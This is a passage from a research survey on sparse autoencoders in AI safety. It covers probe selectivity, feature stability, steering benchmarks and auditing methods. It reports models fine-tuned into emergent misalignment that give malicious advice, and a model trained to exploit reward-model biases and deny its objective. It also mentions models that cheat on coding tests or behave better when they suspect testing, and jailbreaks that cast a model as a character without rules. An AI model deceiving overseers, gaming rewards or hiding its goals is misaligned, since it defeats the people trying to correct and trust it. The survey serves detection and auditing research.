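Adding a label term to recover the small direction may not be worthwhile for detection alone, because raw activations still contain that direction and a probe can use them. The stronger reason to recover it is to have a decoder direction for steering, or a feature that can appear in an explanation alongside the others. A fair test would train the same SAE on the same prompts with and without the label term, then fit probes to both sets of reconstructions using jailbreaks that neither SAE had seen.

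## Whether the features belong to the model or to the training method

Suppose an SAE has a feature that is active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones. It's tempting to conclude that the model has a concept of harm and that this feature shows where it is. That conclusion combines three claims:

1. The activations contain the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.
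2. The model represents harm as one unit, with its own direction.
3. The model uses that direction when it produces its answers.

The first claim can be true without the others. A model might add a direction a to the activation when a text contains an insult and a perpendicular direction b when it contains a threat, while its later layers respond only to a. A probe along a + b detects toxic text well, so the activation contains the information. But the model has no single unit for toxicity, and the b component of the probe's direction does not affect the model's output. A feature along a + b could score as well on a test set as one that satisfied all three claims.

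### When the classifier does the work

A flexible classifier can learn a task that the model never learned. If an activation reveals which word the model is reading, for example, a probe can memorise which words are usually nouns, even if the model has no representation of nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random one of the same 45 tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Nothing about English connects a word with its random tag, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and recalling the tag. They then computed

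selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network did nearly as well on the random tags, which have no linguistic content. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

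Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb, and may leave a rather trivial task. The control score also depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with one whose weights were random. A high control score can therefore mean that the activations make words easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang also found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer makes word identity easier to read.

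Safety labels need a different control because they apply to whole prompts. If every prompt had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new prompts, because it could not have learned their labels in training. A closer equivalent would give each topic or source dataset a random label and test on new prompts from the same topics or datasets. If a probe learned those labels as easily as the real ones, its success at detecting harm might come from recognising topics or datasets. Fomin found that many of the top features in attack detectors depended on which datasets were in the training mix, so this risk is realistic.

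The same worry applies to a reserved feature, since it learns from labels much as a linear probe does. When labels shape the whole encoder, far more weights could memorise them.

### SAEs with random parts

Reconstruction training doesn't use labels, so a fixed SAE can't memorise them. But researchers still use labels to search tens of thousands of features for a match, and a large enough set of random features will contain some that match by chance.

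In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs perform when some of their directions stay random or close to it. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. The second kept its encoder directions random and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

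They tested how well the single best feature could classify texts, for instance by the author's profession or the programming language. With 225 active features per token, accuracy was 0.70 for both the ordinary SAE and the version with a random decoder, and 0.65 for the version with a random encoder.

They also tested causal editing. Take the sentence "Paris is in France". The researchers encode the token "Paris", replace some of its feature values with those from "Tokyo", decode the result and let the model continue. A good edit changes the country to Japan but leaves other facts about Paris alone, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the target and success at preserving the rest. These are the results with 160 active features per token:

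| SAE | Variance explained | Best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match fully trained SAEs, but this holds only when you pick the best random version for each test. Probing uses only the code, which comes from the encoder, so a random decoder affects it only weakly. The random encoder is the fairer comparison, and it scored 0.638 against 0.721 for the fully trained SAE, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing changes the model through the decoder, and the random decoder scored 0.554 on that test against 0.720 for the fully trained SAE.

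The editing scores also need a baseline. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails completely on the target and preserves everything else. On Llama 3 8B, one handicapped SAE explained none of the variance and classified texts at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The test hardly distinguished between the two SAEs on that model, so their scores are weak evidence about the quality of either one.

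The soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE at editing on Gemma, but it had more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. Overall, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, with only three training runs of each kind.

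Training therefore does teach SAEs something, but the random encoder's results are still a problem for anyone who infers a unit from a feature's match with a label. A feature can match a label moderately well even when its direction is almost perpendicular to the concept's. For a concept direction fixed in advance, the closest of 73,728 random directions will have a cosine of only about 0.1 to it. Yet the best random feature classified texts well above chance, presumably because the classes differ along many directions at once.

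Explaining a large share of the variance doesn't rule this out. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs they tried explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the concepts, and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. The researchers present all these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

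### Different runs, different features

If SAE features were the model's own units, every training run should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward networks, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

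In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Most reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75 per cent average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, possibly because the model and dictionary were smaller.

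When the researchers removed stable features from the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of GPT-2, the model's predictions worsened far more than when they removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features were active less than half as often, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. This is partly reassuring, because a feature for a broad concept is more likely to be stable. But the features most relevant to safety may also be rare, which makes them more likely to be unstable.

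A feature can fail to reappear even when both SAEs have learned the same structure. Suppose the model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, in a plane. One SAE has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in that plane, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane, but the closest features from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features from different runs fell in similar subspaces. But those subspaces had an effective size of around 60 per cent of the activation's dimensions, so some overlap is unsurprising.

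The number of features also changes what an SAE finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE features form a unique and complete list of units that can't be divided further. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Features of this second kind could replace existing features in the smaller SAE.

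A larger dictionary can add features that a smaller one lacks, but it can also replace the smaller one's features with combinations of them. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, an SAE with six features can have one for each, but an SAE with nine can have one for every combination, such as a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, as it did in the earlier example of toxicity and insults. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

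That split doesn't show which version the model uses. The second SAE has its own sparsity penalty and is trained to break features into parts, whether or not GPT-2 has a separate unit for Einstein. Leask and colleagues advise trying several SAE sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

Stability is useful evidence that a feature belongs to the model, but the training method can also produce stable features. The loss favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", so an SAE of that size could learn the combination in every run. Retraining with new seeds can't reveal a bias that all the runs share, only choices that depend on chance.

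### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A match can't show that the model uses a feature, so researchers intervene on the activations and look for a change in the output. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is the best-known comparison of methods for doing so. For each of four layers in Gemma 2's chat models, it took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the methods that needed labels had 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included misleading texts, which used a related word in a different sense.

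For steering, a language model gave each output three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a 0 on any one of them makes the overall score 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat a single word.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
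| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, uses labels to train one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, scored 0.615 for steering.

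Using labels to choose the SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods. A direction can clearly detect a concept well without being good at changing the model's behaviour, so a good detection score is poor evidence for the third claim. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

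The model may still use the concept even though the probe failed. The difference vector came from the same labels and steered more than twice as well. As with AlignSAE, the weights that best detect a concept can differ from the direction that adds it to the model's activations.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's poor results may be partly due to the feature descriptions. An automatic system wrote them, and it tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. If a description is wrong, steering with its feature can't produce the concept that the test measures.

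### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov answered in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025) that the SAEs were fine but the features had been chosen badly. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. One input feature in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. An output feature for hair led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

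To find output features, they compute which 20 tokens a feature's decoder direction would favour if it went straight to the model's output layer. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take the highest-ranked of those tokens:

output score = increase in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is near 1 if amplifying the feature makes one of its tokens almost certain, and near 0 if it has no such effect. Calculating it requires no labelled examples. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, while those in late layers mostly had high output scores, and few features had both.

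Here is what happened to the steering scores on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it comes from their rerun, which scored higher even before filtering. At layer 31, the filter raised the score by only about a fifth. They suggest the rerun differed because they sampled other instructions or because the judge was unstable. They didn't rerun the rival methods, which might also have scored higher. Each concept in the test comes with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept, and the filtered average covers only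 concepts for which the SAE has a good output feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the descriptions instead. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature predicts a tag if it is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. After removing rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs.

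On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but worse than prompting. They came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features chosen almost entirely by what activates them could steer well. That seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that input features are bad for steering. The results probably differ because a feature active throughout a post about baseball tracks a topic, whereas Arad and colleagues' input score picks out features tied to single words.

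The test covers only the 50 best matches from SAEs with 131,000 features. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with the old descriptions, so the concepts were probably easier. Both replies show that some SAE features are good for steering, but not that someone with a particular safety concept in mind will find a feature for it.

A feature that people can interpret easily might seem the best candidate, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found only a weak relationship. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each an interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts will activate it. They compared the SAEs' ranking on this score with their ranking on AxBench's steering score using Kendall's τ:

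τ = share of pairs ranked the same way − share ranked in opposite ways

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about 0.30. If there are no ties, this means the SAE with the higher interpretability score is also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with 520 or more active features per token. A weak correlation makes sense because the interpretability score measures only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the output.

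Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score. The percentage gain from selection had no clear relationship with interpretability (τ = −0.07). They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the features that steer best. But an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this correlation doesn't test their conclusion. They could test it by comparing interpretability with the steering scores after selection.

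### What steering shows about ordinary computation

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm a feature's label because steering is a causal experiment. They also call steering "controlled damage", and the damage limits what the experiment shows.

Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(h − 5), where h is the strength of the activation along some direction. On ordinary text, h stays between 0 and 2, so the output is 0 and the direction has no effect through this layer. Steering with h = 20 raises the output to 15, and the model's text may change completely. The experiment shows that the model can respond to the direction, even though it never does in normal use. Steering often uses such extreme values. Arad and colleagues, for instance, compute the output score after raising a feature by 10 times the largest feature value in the prompt.

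Steering can also succeed when the model has no single feature for the concept. If a model has separate directions for insults and threats and responds to both, adding their sum will make its text more toxic, even though nothing in the model represents toxicity as a whole. Training can be designed to find such a direction. ReFT-r1 learns its direction partly by making the desired text more probable, so its success at steering shows that the training worked but doesn't show how the model normally uses that direction.

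An intervention that has no effect is just as ambiguous. The model might store the same information in two places, so that its behavior changes only if the researcher removes both copies. Or it might have used the information before the layer where the researcher intervened.

Interventions that keep values in their normal range are more informative. One option is to remove a feature on prompts where it is naturally active and check whether the behaviour changes as expected from its label. Another is to copy values from one real input to another, as in the edit from Paris to Tokyo. The model has produced each copied value itself, although the combination may be unusual. But the editing test also uses labels to train a mask that selects which features to copy. A good result shows that some group of features, possibly a large one, carries the fact and affects the answer.

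### How much each kind of match can support

A feature from a fixed SAE supports the first claim if it still matches the concept on new prompts, because the SAE computes its code from the activation alone. To test the second claim, a researcher should compare the feature with the best one from an SAE of the same size with a random encoder, and check whether the feature reappears in SAEs with other seeds and sizes. A feature that passes is a reasonable candidate for a unit of the model, but this doesn't prove that it is one, since the sparsity penalty can produce the same artificial combination every time. Testing the third claim requires intervening on that feature at normal strengths.

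When a feature is trained on labels, its match to a concept provides almost no evidence for the second claim, because the loss required one feature per concept. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute AlignSAE's one-to-one mapping to the training. Shuffled labels can help test the first claim, as in ClasSAE, where the classes became predictable only with real labels. Interventions can test the third claim. AlignSAE's swaps are better evidence than GSAE's steering scores, which include fixed refusals that the model didn't write. But the swaps still show how the model responds to an added direction, not what it does without one.

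A raw-activation probe supports only the first claim, which may be enough for a monitor. If the score reliably separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, detection doesn't depend on whether the model has one unit for harm or fifty. The third claim could still matter when developers update the model. If the model doesn't use the signal, further training could erase it without changing the model's behaviour, and the probe would stop working with no outward sign. Losing a signal that the model relies on would be easier to notice, because the model's answers would probably change too.

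## Finding problems that nobody has labelled

Probes, reserved features and safety terms in the loss all require labels, so they can find only problems that somebody has already thought of. But training might give a model a harmful behaviour that nobody expected. One of the main arguments for a fixed SAE is that reconstruction training can produce features for things that nobody thought to label.

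An SAE has thousands or even millions of features, most of them irrelevant, so somebody still has to decide which to read. Researchers usually narrow the list by running two sets of texts through one model, or the same texts through two versions of a model, and ranking the features by how much their average values differ. Feature probes start with the same ranking, but here a person reads the top features instead of fitting a classifier on them.

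### Faults in datasets

The simplest discoveries of this kind are flaws in the data. When Smith and colleagues compared their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the features that best separated them responded to question marks. Every harmful prompt was an instruction, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with raw-activation probes without reading through the prompts. They also point out that the SAE can come from a different model, because the fault is in the data. Someone could use a small model with public SAEs to check data meant for a much larger one.

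Kantamneni and colleagues found two more faults. One was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it did not match the labels were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25 per cent of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with only 13 per cent in an earlier check, so some of the differences may be mistakes by the language models.

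On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which was more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. All three were about equally accurate over the whole test set. Matching the original label counts as an error on the mislabelled sentences, so a classifier that has learned the labels less closely does better on them, and even random guessing would get about half right. The result suggests that bad labels affected the single feature less, but it doesn't show that the feature is better at identifying grammatical sentences.

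The other fault was in a dataset of passages by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written passages usually ended with a full stop, and the human ones more often ended with a space. Since the probes used only the last token, they could classify passages by this difference alone.

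Kantamneni and colleagues later found both faults without an SAE. Logistic regression on raw activations picked out many of the same mislabelled sentences. When they ran the other dataset's classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation.

The SAE still has two advantages for this work. It can separate several faults, while a probe combines them into one direction. If harmful prompts are longer, contain no questions and end in brackets, the probe's highest-scoring texts may reveal only the strongest of these differences. An SAE also saves time because public websites already provide descriptions and examples for many features. But the descriptions can be misleading. One feature detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors, so somebody reading only the descriptions would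 have missed it.

### The characters behind emergent misalignment

Unlabelled problems are harder to find. The most detailed example concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and co-workers discovered when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health and law. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

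The label "bad car advice" describes the training data but doesn't explain this change. To find an explanation, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on ordinary text from GPT-4o's pretraining, using the middle layer, and they left it fixed. The search had four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average value had increased.
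2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features to see which ones made it malicious.
3. For the 40 strongest, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, then kept the ten best features.
4. They steered the fine-tuned models away from these ten features to see whether the bad behaviour decreased, and read the texts where each feature was most active.

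The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules, and separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm or satire.

These features suggested an explanation. During pretraining, GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including some who would give bad advice on purpose. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, so the model also shows more of their other behaviour. To test part of this, Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured its loss on the training sets. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice, so training on bad advice directly favours a stronger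 persona.

However, they chose the features by looking at models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts a group of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random controls. This makes it less likely that the persona is only a description fitted to the misaligned models afterwards.

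The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It was already clearly more active when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. The score rose above zero only once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

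By then, though, the researchers were watching a feature they had already found with the help of a test for misalignment. The early warning shows that a known feature can detect a problem before a particular test does, but not that someone without the test would have known which feature to watch.

Wang and colleagues examined this by repeating the first step with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. A person could read 73 descriptions, so the method greatly narrowed the search. But two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, and the person would still have to recognise the important ones. The ranking also averaged over nine models that the researchers knew to be misaligned. They did not attempt the steering step without the test.

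Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. The behaviour was already known, a language model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow enough for its effects to stand out. The toxic persona feature also doesn't detect every case of malicious behaviour. It was not very active in GPT-4o models that became partly incoherent and occasionally malicious after fine-tuning on some datasets written by people. Wang and colleagues think the behaviour of those models had a different cause.

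They didn't run a controlled comparison without an SAE, but they report that it helped them progress faster than simpler methods did. They also describe work by Soligo and co-workers, who computed a difference vector between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the vector made a model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better, so the vector was enough to control the behaviour once the answers had been labelled. The SAE contributed the idea of a persona and separate features for sarcasm and toxicity, which a single difference vector would have combined.

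### An objective that the model hides

Anthropic designed a harder test in 2025, in which four teams investigated a language model that had been trained to conceal an objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to deny doing so. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used SAEs to discover this behaviour and trace it to the training data.

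The SAE had some help in that exercise because it had been exposed to the synthetic documents that taught the model about the biases, which gave it a good chance to learn features for them. Methods that used only the model's text also found clues. When the auditors had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person passage about "the assistant", 11.4 per cent did.

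Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, removed both kinds of help. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 biases, such as a supposed preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited the biases, and finally to resist questions about its objective. The model also exploited biases they had left out of the second stage. After the final stage, it almost never disclosed its objective, and both ways of sampling its text stopped working.

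They then applied a public SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. They summed each feature's values at the start of the assistant's turn across many prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film, encouraging the user to vote or writing a number with needless decimals. It was also active on the documents describing the biases. An SAE trained before the problem existed had therefore picked up something that these different habits had in common.

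But the researchers knew the secret when they examined the 20 features. One of them was active on the new model's film recommendations, but in the original Llama it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, including machine learning. An auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have ignored it. To notice the pattern, the auditor would have had to read the new model's conversations and wonder why a technical feature was active there. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run the exercise with outside teams, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped one.

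Fine-tuning can change what a feature responds to. A fixed SAE lets researchers compare two models using the same list of features, but the descriptions of those features come from the older model and may not fit the newer one. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn features for two models together.

### When the concept is the answer

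*Position* attributes SAEs' poor results in some tests and good results in others to the difference between known and unknown concepts. In detection and steering, people specify a concept and the method has to act on it. In discovery, the method has to find the concept, which may be a familiar one that nobody could have named beforehand as the answer. On this view, SAEs can lose to simple baselines on known concepts and still be very useful for finding unknown ones. Barez and colleagues' advice to use SAEs for exploration fits this view.

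One of the main examples in *Position* is a study by Movva and co-workers of why some news headlines get more clicks. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted clicks, and asked a language model to describe them. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Movva also co-wrote *Position*, so the example isn't independent support for it. In a second example, Anthropic researchers studied how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. They confirmed this by intervening on the model.

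An imperfect feature can be enough for discovery, because the hypothesis it suggests can be tested without the SAE. Suppose a feature misses 40 per cent of the headlines about protests. It would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest that headlines about protests get more clicks. Somebody can then label the headlines directly and test whether they do. The test also catches features that suggest something false.

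This defence works less well for problems that the features never suggest, because testing can rule out bad hypotheses without revealing which ones are missing. Reconstruction training is most likely to leave out rare concepts, so an SAE can be a good source of ideas about common patterns but a poor way to establish that a model has no dangerous ones.

The distinction is also less sharp than it appears, because somebody still had to supply an outcome or a contrast in which the unknown concept would show up. The study of headlines needed no label for protests, but it did need click counts for every headline, and Wang and colleagues needed a model before and after fine-tuning. Movva and co-workers also applied the method to the human ratings that developers use to train chat models, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses. This useful safety finding depended on a record of which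 response each rater preferred. Ranking by differences won't reveal a problem that is equally present in both models or both groups of texts.

*Position* acknowledges that some people may consider known concepts more important, and that SAEs may yet become competitive on them. In safety work, discovering a concept comes before monitoring it. Once a search has uncovered a toxic persona, for example, a developer can collect examples of it and train a probe on raw activations to monitor it.

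### What happens to the free features

Supporters of label-trained autoencoders can reply that the method still allows discovery. Out of many thousands of features, SCAR reserves only one for labels and AlignSAE six, which leaves nearly the whole dictionary for finding something unexpected.

Nobody seems to have tested how well this works. The experiments with SCAR, G-SAE and AlignSAE measure how well the reserved features match their concepts and, in some cases, how well the SAE reconstructs activations, but they don't test whether somebody can use the free features to find an unlabelled problem. Kulkarni and colleagues scored the unlabelled features of their image SAE for interpretability, but a dictionary of interpretable features can still lack the one an auditor needs.

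In the G-SAE reconstruction results, reserving 24 features damaged a public SAE far more than reserving one, which suggests that the damage depends on the number of labels. Even a small average loss could matter if it fell mostly on rare features.

AlignSAE's decorrelation loss creates a more specific risk. Suppose 10 per cent of prompts are toxic, and the reserved toxicity feature has the value 1 on those and 0 on the rest. A free feature for a cruel, sarcastic character has the value 1 on 2 per cent of prompts, all of them toxic. Its covariance with the reserved feature is

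0.02 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.018

An equally common feature for baseball, unrelated to toxicity, has a covariance of 0. The loss therefore discourages the free feature for the cruel character but not the baseball feature. Yet an auditor who already has a toxicity label would learn much more from the cruel character feature, because it could explain why the toxic text appears. The penalty has a small weight, so reconstruction may still preserve such features, but it would take an experiment to find out.

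The reply is weaker for designs that train the whole dictionary with labels. In ClasSAE, training on labels made reconstruction worse and could pull any feature towards the labelled classes. Such an SAE may still represent unlabelled concepts, but it has no separate group of features trained without the labels.

Researchers could use the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released to test whether training an SAE on safety labels makes it less useful for finding unlabelled problems. They could train two SAEs on the same activations, one of them with labels for harmful requests, and give each to a group of auditors who don't know about the reward-model biases. If both groups found the hidden objective equally often, the labels would have done little harm in that case. A simpler test would compare how highly each SAE's best feature for the biases ranks.

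Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping two SAEs. Fine-tuning a copy of a public SAE with labels takes little computation and leaves the original unchanged, so they can use the copy for steering and the original to look for unlabelled problems. The trade-off matters mainly when developers are training a new SAE from scratch and have the resources to train only one.

### Tools that translate activations into text

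Even if an unlabelled SAE is better for discovery than a label-trained one, other methods may be better than both. Researchers have become especially interested in whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on this with Claude Sonnet, in which simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods. *Position* would predict this result because test awareness is now a known concept, so researchers can write some prompts that look like tests and others that don't, and use the difference between their activations to steer the model.

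Finding out that a model suspects it is being tested on a particular occasion is a different task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for it. Kantamneni also led the comparison on 113 datasets that found little benefit from SAE probes. The new tool is an autoencoder whose code is a passage of text instead of a list of features. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activation close to the original.

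During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. They also ran an automated test in which AI agents used the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

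A sentence can express how concepts relate, whereas an SAE gives a list that the reader has to put together. With an SAE, "test", "user" and "suspicion" might all be active whether the model suspects a test or is reading a story about somebody who does. However, training rewards autoencoders that write descriptions for reconstruction, and doesn't directly reward them for making the descriptions true or readable. They could therefore leave out small or rare signals, as SAEs do, and a fluent sentence may make such an omission harder to notice.

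Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, where it needs to know what a model was responding to when it acted. Another is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Translating activations into text is one way to inspect them.

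Finding unlabelled problems may not require an autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use the neurons inside a model's MLPs, each of which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream whenever it is active. They argue that these neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers thought. By comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. Using neurons requires no labels or extra training, so an SAE is worth training only if it reveals more than they do. But this method also depends on having an earlier version of the model that doesn't have the problem.
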